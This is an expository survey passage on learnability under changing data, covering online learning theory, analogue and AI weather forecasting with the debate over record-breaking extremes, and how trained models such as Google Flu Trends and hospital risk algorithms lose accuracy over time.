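Blanchard and colleagues also studied contextual bandits, where the learner sees only the consequence of the action it chose. A lender is in this position when it learns nothing about the applicants it refuses. If there are finitely many actions and the relation between applicants, actions and rewards stays fixed, the learnable processes are the same as in ordinary online learning. An optimistically universal rule again exists in this case, but it has to keep experimenting. If the set of actions is countably infinite,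 the stricter inductive condition applies. If it is uncountable, learning is impossible unless the rewards vary continuously with the action.

### When the target belongs to a known class

Universal consistency requires success on every target function, but most applications need less. For example, a lender who knows that applicants default exactly when their debt reaches some unknown cutoff needs a method that succeeds only on targets of that form. Hanneke and Wang (2025), in *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes*, worked out what is possible for every class of targets with two labels.

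The answer depends on two kinds of branching tree. In a Littlestone tree, each node is an input with one branch for each label, and for every finite path from the root, some function in the class must agree with all the labels on it. Suppose the class consists of rules that predict default when an applicant's debt is above some cutoff. The first node can be the middle of the range of possible cutoffs. Either label leaves half of the range, the next node is the middle of that half, and with real-valued debts the halving can continue forever. In a VCL (Vapnik–Chervonenkis–Littlestone) tree, each node is a batch of inputs, the batches grow by one at each level, and every combination of labels within a batch must be possible. A VCL tree for cutoffs cannot reach the second level, where each batch has two applicants, because no cutoff predicts that the applicant with less debt will default and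 the one with more will repay.

| Trees in the class | Which processes are learnable online? | Does one rule work for all of them? |
|---|---|---|
| No infinite Littlestone tree | All | Yes, with finitely many errors |
| An infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree | All | No |
| An infinite VCL tree | Only some | For some classes |

Real-valued cutoffs belong in the middle row. If the lender knew the next million debts in advance, but not their labels, the cutoff could divide them in only 1,000,001 ways. The lender could then predict each label by majority vote among the divisions still possible. Each error would rule out at least half of those divisions, so the lender would make fewer than 20 errors. But if the lender does not know the sequence, each new debt may fall in the middle of the range still in doubt. Whatever prediction rule the lender uses, some sequence of this kind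 makes it err about half the time.

If debts are whole numbers of dollars, the class moves to the first row. Once an applicant with a debt of $50,000 defaults, only finitely many cutoffs remain, so no path containing a default can branch forever. The number of errors is then finite on every sequence, but no single limit holds for all sequences. Dawid and Tewari (2022), in *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes*, required the worst excess loss over all processes to tend to zero. They proved that this is possible only if the class's Littlestone trees have a finite maximum depth, known as the Littlestone dimension. Whole-dollar cutoffs have no such maximum, because a wide enough range allows any number of halvings. Yet their VC dimension is only 1, so the class is among the easiest to learn under i.i.d. sampling.

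For classes in the last row, Hanneke and Wang proved that a process is learnable if and only if a suitable countable list of fixed predictors exists. A list is suitable if, for every target, one can choose a predictor from it for each number of observations so that the average error tends to zero and the logarithm of the predictor's position grows more slowly than the number of observations. A single learning rule works for all learnable processes if and only if a single list is suitable for all of them.

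The class of all functions passes this test, and the condition on processes then reduces to the online condition. An optimistically universal rule therefore exists for the class of all functions but not for real-valued cutoffs, even though cutoffs are a much smaller class. This is because restricting the target functions makes more sequences learnable, and the rule has to succeed on all of them.

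Hanneke and Wang obtained the same classification when the labels need not fit the class and the learner's errors are compared with those of the best member of the class. *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026) extends part of the theory to more than two labels. It uses another kind of tree to characterise the classes for which every process is learnable.

### No rates and no test

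The theory allows the inputs to shift in almost any way, but the function that links them to labels has to stay fixed. It therefore covers covariate shift. Under concept shift, it offers only the weaker guarantee of predicting about as well as the best fixed function. The loss must also be bounded. Otherwise, a target function can give each new region a value so extreme that a single error outweighs everything before it. With an unbounded loss, universal consistency is possible only when the sequence visits finitely many different inputs, which rules out even i.i.d. draws from a continuous distribution.

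Universal consistency also does not guarantee any rate of learning. In Blanchard's example, run length grows only logarithmically with the number of runs. After a million runs, or about 15 million observations, the capped rule still has an error rate of about 20%, while always predicting 0 would give an error rate of only about 7%.

Hanneke proved that, with infinitely many possible inputs, no test is guaranteed to eventually settle on the correct answer about whether a data sequence is learnable. For any proposed test, the proof constructs a sequence on which the test fails. The sequence repeats one input until the test is more likely than not to answer "learnable", then produces a new input at every step until the test is more likely than not to answer "unlearnable", and keeps alternating between the two. If the test keeps changing its answer, it never settles on the correct one. If it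 stops changing its answer, the sequence continues in the same way forever and the answer is wrong.

With digital records, learning can be possible in theory but impractical. A record of ten 32-bit features has about 2 × 10^96 possible values. Because this number is finite, every sequence of such records satisfies both conditions, even one that repeats no record until it has used them all. The conditions require a sequence to return to familiar regions, but they do not limit how long this takes.

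## Can a high-dimensional system such as the weather be predicted from past records alone?

AI models that learned from about 40 years of weather now match or beat the best physics-based forecasts, even though the weather seems to repeat too rarely to be forecast from past records alone. For many physical systems, a formula gives the average time before a familiar state returns, and for the weather this time is far longer than the age of the universe.

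Until the First World War, forecasters relied largely on memory. They looked for an earlier weather map that resembled today's and predicted what had followed it. Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues (2012), in *The prediction of future from the past*, describe how the meteorologist Edward Lorenz turned this habit into an explicit method in the 1960s, known as forecasting by analogues:

1. Record the state of the system at regular intervals as a list of numbers.
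2. Search the record for a past state within a distance ε of the present one.
3. Predict that the system will now do what it did after that past state.

The method needs no theory of the atmosphere. It assumes only that similar states develop in similar ways and that the record contains a state similar enough to today's.

### How long a match takes to appear

In 1890 Henri Poincaré proved that a deterministic system with a bounded range of states almost always comes back close to where it started. His theorem doesn't give the return time, but a lemma Mark Kac proved in 1947 gives the average. If an ergodic system spends a share P of its time in some region, it returns there every 1/P steps on average, because about MP of the steps in a long run of M fall in that region.

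Suppose a match must agree with today's state to within a fraction ε of the full range in each of D independent directions. If the states are spread evenly, a share of about ε^D of them match, so the average wait for a match is about (1/ε)^D steps. For 5% precision, that is 20^D steps. Each step in the table is six hours. The last column gives the precision of the best match expected among the 58,000 states of a 40-year record, found by solving the same formula for ε.

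| Dimension D | Steps between 5% matches | Time between 5% matches | Best match in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | 5.5 years | 3% |
| 10 | 10^13 | 7 billion years | 33% |
| 20 | 10^26 | 7 × 10^22 years | 58% |
| 1,000 | 10^1301 | 10^1298 years | 99% |

D, the dimension of the system's attractor, is the number of directions in which the system varies, and it can be much smaller than the number of variables. Cecconi and colleagues simulated a toy atmosphere devised by Lorenz, whose variables are arranged in a ring, like weather stations along a line of latitude. With their settings, the version with 21 variables had a dimension of 3.1 and the version with 20 had a dimension of 6.6. A record of 100 states was long enough for a 1% match with 21 variables, but 10 million states were too few with 20.

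The exact wait depends on the shape of the attractor, and the formula would have required over a million states in the easier case. The simulations did confirm how the wait grows as the match gets closer. A match ten times closer takes about 1,300 times as long to find in 3.1 dimensions and about 4 million times as long in 6.6.

Gammaitoni and Vulpiani (2024), in *Prediction and Inference*, write that the atmosphere's dimension is probably between 1,000 and 10,000. According to Popovich (2026), in *Contraction versus Recurrence*, the meteorologist Huug van den Dool used the relation between an archive's size and the quality of its matches to calculate in 1994 that matching the weather of one hemisphere to within observational accuracy would take about 10^30 years of records.

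The main obstacle is the rarity of past states that closely match the present one, rather than chaos. Chaos limits how long a good match stays useful, because small differences grow exponentially, but matches can be just as rare in a perfectly regular system. For example, 20 frictionless pendulums whose periods have no common multiple each swing regularly, but all 20 return together to within 5% of their present positions only once in about 10^26 steps. Cecconi and colleagues make the same point with a chain of oscillators.

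### The case against theory-free forecasting

Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, used Kac's lemma to dispute the 2008 claim by Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, that the flood of data had made the scientific method obsolete. Even with complete and precise measurements of every relevant variable, the length of record needed to find a past state close to the present one grows exponentially with the dimension of the system. Above about ten dimensions, a match to within 5% will in practice never turn up. In reality, forecasting is even harder, because forecasters seldom know which variables make up the state. Hosni and Vulpiani concluded that prediction from past data alone faces "insurmountable problems" and that the best strategy combines data with modelling.

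Hosni and Vulpiani also appeal to the history of weather forecasting. Lewis Fry Richardson, whose book on the subject appeared in 1922, calculated a six-hour forecast from the equations of fluid motion, with disappointing results. The equations were correct, but they also described fast waves irrelevant to the weather. Decades later, Jule Charney and John von Neumann succeeded with simplified equations that left these waves out. Hosni and Vulpiani infer that more data can make forecasts worse. But Richardson was not forecasting from past records, so the episode is better evidence about the choice of variables than about the length of a record.

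Tides are an example of a system that past records can predict. Pierre-Simon Laplace had worked out the governing equations, but nobody could solve them for real coastlines. Lord Kelvin and George Darwin instead treated the water level at a port as a sum of 10 or 20 regular waves and fitted the size of each wave to that port's records. They built a machine of gears and pulleys to do the sums, and ports used such machines until digital computers replaced them. Small-scale turbulence gives the sea a huge number of dimensions, but later studies of water levels found an effective dimension of only three to four. With so few dimensions, past records often contain a close match to the present state.

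Even this success relied partly on theory, because Kelvin and Darwin took the frequencies of the waves from astronomy and only their sizes from the data.

### Learning how states change

AI weather models are neural networks that take in the state of the whole atmosphere and predict its state a few hours later. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input extends the forecast to ten days or more. Most of these models contain no equations of motion. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) lists the training periods of three well-known models: 1979–2019 for GraphCast, 1979–2017 for Pangu-Weather and 39 years for FuXi. All three learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Successive states in ERA5 are strongly dependent, so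 for many purposes the effective sample size is far smaller than the number of states. The climate also warmed over the period.

The AI models' forecasts are nevertheless very good. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of temperature over land in 2022. Its main measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the distance between the forecast's probability distribution and the outcome. For forecasts three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 had a CRPS 25% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of 50 simulations with slightly different starting conditions. WeatherGen, the operational version of another AI model called GenCast, had a CRPS 17% lower than the ensemble's.

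If the atmosphere has close to 1,000 dimensions, no state in a 40-year archive comes close to matching the ones these models forecast. Kac's lemma is a theorem, so the weak point in Hosni and Vulpiani's argument must be elsewhere. They assumed that a forecaster without a theory can use only time series and analogues. Cecconi and colleagues extended the limit to every method that must collect enough recurrences. But a forecaster who learns how states change does not need any whole state to recur. For example, a forecaster can learn the period of each of the 20 pendulums by watching a few swings, then use the periods to predict all later positions, long before the full arrangement repeats.

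Something similar may be true of the weather. Over six hours, the air above Paris responds mainly to conditions within a limited distance, and the same physics applies everywhere. On a grid of about a million points, 40 years of data therefore contain some 60 billion local examples, although neighbouring ones are far from independent. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies suggesting that AI weather models learn some atmospheric dynamics. In one, the models predicted how the atmosphere responds to small local disturbances unlike anything in the training data. In the other, their short-range forecasts held up fairly well in a changed climate.

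Popovich compared how much data matching and learning need in a much simpler system, the Lorenz equations, which have three variables and an attractor of dimension 2.05. The forecaster sees only one variable and uses its recent values to reconstruct the full state. The average wait for a match within 0.2 standard deviations was 222 steps, rising to 607 for a match within 0.1 and 1,636 for one within 0.05. Extrapolating from these figures, a match within one millionth of a standard deviation would take about 2 trillion steps.

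The alternative is an observer, such as a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the state and corrects it with each new measurement. The size of the correction depends on the gain, which is calculated from a fitted linear model. The gain came within one part in a million of its final value in 107 steps. Its remaining error shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step, so the work needed to reach an error of ε grows only like log(1/ε), while the work needed for matching grows like (1/ε)^D.

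This comparison makes the observer's task look easier than it is. As Popovich acknowledges, ε measures the closeness of a match in one case and the error in the gain in the other. The count of 107 steps also excludes the data needed to fit the linear model. The theorem covers only low-dimensional systems that a linear model can approximate locally, so it does not prove that the weather is learnable. Chaos still limits how far ahead an observer can forecast. But the result shows that a system need not be hard to predict just because a match takes a long time to appear.

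AI weather forecasts also rely on physical theory through their data. ECMWF produced ERA5 by combining observations with a physical model, which fills in what nobody measured. Most AI models also start each forecast from conditions prepared by a physics-based system, although the first models that work directly from observations have appeared. Most of these forecasts therefore still combine data with modelling, as Hosni and Vulpiani advise.

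### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A learned rule may fail where the record contains no examples. Sun and colleagues tested this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model that predicts six hours at a time. They trained it on ERA5 data for 1979–2015, with and without strong tropical cyclones, and tested it on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018–2023. To remove storms of Categories 3 to 5, they deleted every state in which the lowest sea-level pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure, and Category 5 corresponds to about 970 hectopascals or less in these data.

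| Data removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, keeping all strong storms | About as good |
| All states with strong storms, also a quarter of the data | Far too weak |
| States with strong storms in one ocean basin only | In that basin, between the full model and the one that saw no strong storms |

Sun and colleagues trained five copies of the model on each dataset, with separate versions for the Western Pacific and the North Atlantic. The random removal shows that the smaller dataset did not cause the failure. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the full model reached Category 5 pressures. The model trained without strong tropical storms first predicted that Lee would weaken, then kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. Even when a forecast began with a storm stronger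 than any in training, the model weakened it towards the strengths in its training data.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. The versions trained with and without strong storms were about equally accurate on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the tracks of the Category 5 storms. Their average losses were similar because they differed only on very rare cases.

When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one basin from the training data, the model still predicted that every Category 5 storm tested there would intensify, and many of its forecasts reached pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, it did about as well as the model trained on all the data. What it learned from strong storms in one ocean evidently carried over to another. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics did not help in the same way. The training data always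 included many of them, but temperature contrasts drive those storms, while heat from condensing water vapour drives tropical cyclones.

Even when trained on the complete data, FourCastNet did not learn the full physics. Within about 200 kilometres of a storm's centre, its winds and pressures violated a balance of forces that holds for the storms in ERA5. Sun and colleagues expect other AI models to also fail to extrapolate, because they learn in much the same way, but they tested only one model because retraining takes so much computing.

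*Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, by Chang and Sapsis (2025), gives a theoretical counterpart. If an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 51 independent draws has a 95% chance of containing none. Chang and Sapsis proved that if a predictor's total error on the missing extremes outweighs its total error on everything else, the distribution of its outputs must differ from the true one by at least a fixed share of the error on the extremes. The theorem assumes the poor performance on extremes. To improve it, they add known or assumed statistics of the extremes during training. Sun and colleagues similarly suggest adding strong storms simulated with physics-based models.

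### The dispute over record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The comparison covered heat, cold and wind that broke local records for 1979–2017. The AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by more. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that the AI models are structurally unable to extrapolate.

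Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, objected that the same pattern would appear even in perfect forecasts of the average outcome. Suppose that on certain summer days the correct forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and that the local record is 40°C. The temperature exceeds the record on 16% of such days, and averages 41°C when it does. Forecasts of the correct mean are therefore too low by an average of 3°C on record-breaking days, and by 4.7°C on days above 42°C. Forecasting 41°C every time would be much more accurate on record-breaking days, but would wrongly predict a record on the other 84%.

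Scoring only the events that occurred therefore rewards exaggeration, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. This affects the comparison because AI models that give a single forecast are usually trained to minimise squared error, which favours the mean of the possible outcomes. HRES simulates one possible outcome, so it does not smooth out the extremes. In the example, the mean forecast never predicts a record, although records occur on 16% of days.

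One response is to recalibrate both kinds of forecast in the same way before scoring them. Biegert and colleagues did this for forecasts of 2020 and found that GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds.

A second examination of the question, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), scored HRES and three AI models on the same 2022 forecasts in several ways. The disputed study's first author was also one of its authors. The table shows the scores for HRES and Microsoft's Aurora, averaged over forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

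| Record | Model | Records missed | Forecast records that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 0.95 |
| Cold | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 0.45 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

HRES generally had the lowest squared error on the records that occurred, which reproduces the original finding. It did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times when the score also counted false alarms. That score is also biased, since it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. The models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, and their rankings differed mainly because some forecast extremes too often and others too rarely. A user who fears missed warnings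 more than false ones could still reasonably prefer HRES.

Ensembles avoid much of this difficulty because they forecast a probability for each outcome. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble over land in 2022, using records for 1979–2021. They applied the CRPS only to the part of each forecast beyond the old record, but included every case, whether or not the record was broken. This penalizes forecasts both for giving too little probability to records that are broken and for giving too much to records that are not. Two days ahead, the AI scores were 18–34% better than ECMWF's for heat and 34–41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, they were only 2–10% better for heat and 9–17% better for cold.

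The results for wind were mixed. Three of the AI ensembles beat ECMWF's by 16–19% two days ahead, while GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse and stayed behind at every lead time. WeatherNext 2 and another model, U-Cast, also fell about 5% behind ten days ahead when the threshold was two local standard deviations beyond the old record. Only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead throughout. In a separate test of single forecasts for 2020, HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on the wind records that occurred, whichever dataset the forecasts were checked against. That test is open to the forecaster's dilemma, but the ensemble results suggest that wind is a real weakness for some AI models.

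For heat, the AI advantage appeared to grow with the margin, reaching 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond the record. This figure needs caution because only 28 combinations of place and time were that hot, and most of the improvement came from cases in which no such record occurred. ECMWF's ensemble had forecast such heat about eight times too often. In those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the ensemble's.

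Wessel and colleagues found a clearer advantage for AI models in forecasting heat, using records for 1979–2017 and forecasts up to five days ahead. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen were 24% and 21% better than ECMWF's ensemble at predicting whether a record would be broken. Between 39% and 45% of the records lay above every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the AI models. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded every member of ECMWF's ensemble even 12 hours ahead, while the AI models still gave substantial probability to values near it. A simple statistical correction reduced the share of records above every ECMWF member to 9–16%, but ECMWF's probabilities for extremes remained less accurate than those of the AI models.

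These rankings also depend on which dataset the forecasts are checked against. Van Velthoven and colleagues examined two-day forecasts of the 2020 heat records in ERA5. Measured against ERA5, the typical error was 1.4 degrees for GraphCast and 2.3 for HRES. Measured against ECMWF's operational analysis, its best estimate of conditions at the time, GraphCast's error was still 1.4 degrees but HRES's was only 0.9. Wessel and colleagues had used the operational analysis, and the AI models' advantage became inconsistent when they switched to ERA5. They therefore also checked the forecasts against observations from 5,778 weather stations, where WeatherNext 2 was 10–19% better than ECMWF's ensemble at predicting records and WeatherGen was 7–16% better.

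Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. Local records are a weak test of extrapolation because the models train on data from the whole globe, and a temperature never recorded in London may be ordinary in Madrid. Sun and colleagues removed strong storms across the entire tropics from the training data, so FourCastNet had no comparable examples to learn from. Its failure in that test is therefore compatible with the success of AI ensembles on local heat records.

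## How much accuracy do trained models lose as time passes?

Many models predict people's behaviour, which changes over time, unlike the physics behind the weather. Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008, used search queries to estimate how many visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness, about two weeks before the CDC published its own figures. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and reached more than double the CDC's figure in the 2012–13 season. The estimates' average error was 56% larger than that of a simple projection from the CDC's older figures. Google had picked about 45 search terms out of 50 million because they fitted 1,152 data points, so some of them probably matched by chance or only because they were also more common in winter. Google's search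 engine also began to suggest searches for flu treatments, which probably made those searches more common whether or not people were ill. Lazer (2014), in *Mistaken Analysis*, wrote that one cause of the errors was Google's assumption that the relation between flu searches and flu cases would stay constant.

### Training on the past, testing on the future

To measure how fast models usually lose accuracy, researchers train a model on data up to a cutoff date and test it on later periods. Much recent work of this kind builds on *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of six prediction tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers under ordinary training, except for deaths in hospital, where it shows the AUROC. This is the probability, here in percent, that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

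| Task | New cases from the training period | Later cases | Later cases, after training on all periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of the person in a school portrait | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Land use in a satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| Death in hospital (AUROC) | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
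| Field of a scientific paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |

Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%, but the six losses in the table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score. Because they included only datasets on which performance fell substantially between the two periods, the benchmark shows how large the losses can be but not how common they are.

The last column shows the effect of adding training data from the later years, which helps test whether the later cases were simply harder. In five of the six tasks, the added data recovered roughly 80% or more of the loss, although some of the gain may come from having more data. For readmission, it lowered accuracy further, so missing recent data cannot explain the drop.

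Yao and colleagues compared 13 training methods, including several designed for changing data. None was consistently better than ordinary empirical risk minimisation. One method, which penalises large changes to a model's parameters, raised accuracy on readmissions from 61% to 66% but lowered it on satellite images from 54% to 44%.

### Temporal drift matrices

The result of such a test can depend heavily on the cutoff date. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, therefore trained each model many times, once for every possible cutoff, and arranged the scores in a temporal drift matrix. The entry M_ij is the score in period j of a model that has learned from all data up to period i. On the diagonal, where i = j, the model faces new cases from the last period it trained on. Where j is greater than i, it faces the future. For accuracy, the decay is

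decay = average of M_ii − average of M_ij over all j > i.

The data were 37,921 American school portraits from 1905 to 2013, 300,000 Amazon product reviews from 2014 to 2023, and the titles and abstracts of arXiv papers posted from 2000 to 2025.

Holzinger and Colletti compared four families of network on the portraits, each in three sizes. A multilayer perceptron treats an image as a list of pixels. Convolutional and residual networks detect small local patterns anywhere in the image, and vision transformers compare patches of the image with one another. Holzinger and Colletti also tested nine networks that other groups had trained on large image collections. They froze these networks and trained only a final layer on the portraits.

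| Model | Accuracy in last training year (%) | Accuracy in later years (%) | Points lost | Share of the margin over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, large | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 32% |
| Residual, large | 90.0 | 76.1 | 13.9 | 35% |
| Multilayer perceptron, large | 84.9 | 72.7 | 12.2 | 35% |
| ConvNeXt-S, frozen | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 | 31% |
| Multilayer perceptron, small | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 | 37% |
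| Vision transformer, large | 68.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 44% |
| DINOv3-S, frozen | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50% |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a network accurate within a period are also the first to become outdated. Convolutional networks find small, informative details, which change with hairstyles, clothing and image quality. Maps of which pixels influenced the predictions fit this account. When the training data ran to 1970 instead of 1950, the areas that influenced the convolutional network's predictions narrowed from the cheeks and mouth to two spots at the eyes, while those for the perceptron stayed spread over the whole picture.

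The results support this explanation less than they first appear to. Guessing is about 50% accurate on this task, so a model that starts at 69% can lose only about 19 points before it does no better than guessing. The large convolutional network lost a smaller share of its margin over guessing than the small perceptron did, and it was still the most accurate model on later portraits. The ranking of models by accuracy lost also depends on the training cutoff. Among models trained on data up to 1944, the frozen networks lost 21 points on average and the convolutional networks lost 17.

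Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that they did not match the families for capacity, which complicates the comparison. The smallest perceptron, convolutional and residual networks lost less than their larger versions. With just under 100,000 parameters each, the perceptron lost 7.1 points and the convolutional network 12.3. With about 2.1 million each, they lost 12.2 and 13.7. Most of the perceptron's apparent robustness disappears once it is large enough to fit the portraits well. The study also averaged only three to five training runs per model and included no significance tests.

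For the reviews, the models predicted the star rating from the text and were scored by squared error, averaged separately for each star rating so that the many five-star reviews would not dominate. Recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, lost the most accuracy. In one, the error rose from 0.70 on reviews from its training period to 0.82 on later ones, compared with a rise from 0.77 to 0.84 in a simple network that ignores word order. A small transformer had the lowest error on later reviews, 0.78, and was also among the best on reviews from its training period. But the simple networks overtook the recurrent ones when the training data ended in early 2014, which left almost a decade of later reviews to predict.

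When models assigned arXiv papers to seven subject categories, 18 of the 20 lost between 2.5 and 3.7 points of AUROC, most starting from 97% or 98%. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that recognising a paper's topic is easy for any model that builds on RoBERTa, the pretrained language model that supplied the word representations. But RoBERTa dates from 2019, so a model with a 2008 cutoff used word representations learned from later text. The test therefore probably understates how much a model from 2008 would have lost. The two exceptions were the frozen language models DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA, which lost 6.5 and 7.3 points. DeBERTa-v3 had been the most stable model on the reviews, so stability on one task does not reliably predict stability on another.

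### Are later cases simply harder?

A drop in accuracy can mean that a model is out of date, or that later cases would be difficult for any model. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, argue that the usual comparison confuses the two. They propose dividing an old model's accuracy by that of a model trained on data from the test period itself:

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ),

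where A(t, τ) is the accuracy in period τ of a model trained on data from period t. If the old model does better than the new one, they set the ratio to 1. Their Temporal Adaptation Score applies the same idea to the next n periods, dividing the old model's average accuracy by the average accuracy of the models trained in each of those periods.

On Yearbook portraits around 1970, one model's accuracy was 99% within its training period but 77% on later years. Its adaptation score, which compares its accuracy with that of up-to-date models, was about 90%. This implies that up-to-date models averaged about 86% on those later years. Of the 22 points lost, about 13 would then be due to harder portraits and 9 to the model being outdated. On satellite images, the adaptation score for ordinary training was 75%, so the old models were much less accurate than up-to-date ones.

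The split between difficulty and age depends on how good the up-to-date model is. If that model has little data from its own period, it will do badly, and the old model will look well adapted. Yao and colleagues' model trained on data from all periods reached 94.6% accuracy on portraits from after 1970. If that model is the standard, harder portraits account for only about 3 of the 18.5 points lost. The two calculations cover different years and models, but both suggest that the loss comes partly from difficulty and partly from age.

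Iovine and colleagues also propose two measures of how long a model lasts. The Stability Horizon is the furthest period ahead at which g is still above a chosen threshold. For satellite images they set the threshold at 0.6, which allows a 40% loss of accuracy. With that threshold, a model that they kept updating until the cutoff lasted 5.1 years on average. The Drift Horizon is the time it takes for the sum of changes in accuracy since training to pass a limit. It compares the model with its own starting accuracy and counts gains as well as losses, so it does not separate the effect of the model's age from the difficulty of the data.

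Models are sometimes more accurate on later data. In Holzinger and Colletti's study, 18 of the 21 models with a 1978 cutoff did better on later portraits than on those of 1978. The large convolutional network scored 86% on 1978 and 91% on later years. The average decay on the portraits therefore comes from earlier cutoffs and hides periods in which accuracy rose.

Fixing the test period and varying the age of the training data holds difficulty constant. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* did this with Hong Kong hospital records, training a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017 and testing all of them on patients from 2018. The AUROC for predicting death was 0.852 with data from 2008, 0.878 with data from 2017, and highest, at 0.881, with data from 2013. Using data that was nine years older therefore lowered the AUROC by less than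 0.03, far less than the drop of 0.18 in Wild-Time's hospital data.

### Changed inputs or a changed relation?

Even when a model is clearly out of date, the remedy depends on what changed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits the change in average loss into two parts. Let Z₀(x) be the expected loss on cases with features x under the old relation between x and y, and Z₁(x) the expected loss under the new one. With E₀ and E₁ for averages over the old and new cases,

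change in risk = ( E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀] ) + E₁[ Z₁ − Z₀ ].

The term in brackets is the effect of covariate shift, and the last term is the effect of a changed relation. In the earlier example, a scorecard's risk rose from 0.14 to 0.20 when the self-employed became half of all applicants. If its error rate on the self-employed also rises from 30% to 40%, its risk rises by another 0.05.

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to estimate the risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days for more than five million patients a year. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the algorithm's original formula to data from 2016 to 2020. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who went to hospital or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and false alarms increased by about 18,300. They found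 no significant drift before the pandemic. Nineteen inputs, including hospital stays and blood test results, had shifted by 2020, but retraining the algorithm without them did not reduce the drift.

Their figures point instead to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both years, so the new mix of inputs barely changed it, but the share of patients who went to hospital or died fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. That fall explains nearly all of the drift, because 18.3% × 2.97/3.76 is 14.5%. The algorithm ranked patients about as well as before, with roughly 48% of those who went to hospital or died in the top tenth in both years, but in the later year it overestimated the average risk.

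The same pattern appeared at a hospital in Western Australia. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on 133,814 emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would need admission, then tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The mix of patients changed considerably, yet the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.860 to an average of 0.875. But the typical gap between predicted and actual admission rates grew from 0.012 to 0.047. The forecast of beds needed each day, which had been almost exact on the original data, was off by an average of 7.4 beds on the later data. Retraining every six months reduced the average error to 4.0 beds.

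In other cases the ranking itself gets worse. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* reports an AUROC of 0.92 in cross-validation on data from 2020 to 2023 but 0.59 on infections from 2024. The share of infections that resisted all the drugs tested had halved, and only three inputs had shifted much. A change in that share alone would not change the AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks resistant cases above non-resistant ones, regardless of how many there are of each. Either the characteristics of the two groups had changed or the first figure was too optimistic. The 2024 figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 60 cases.

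In lending, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes checking first whether a new mix of loans explains a scorecard's decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attributing the rest to a changed relation between the inputs and the outcome. The remainder is hard to interpret because it also includes the effects of any relevant factors the lender never recorded.

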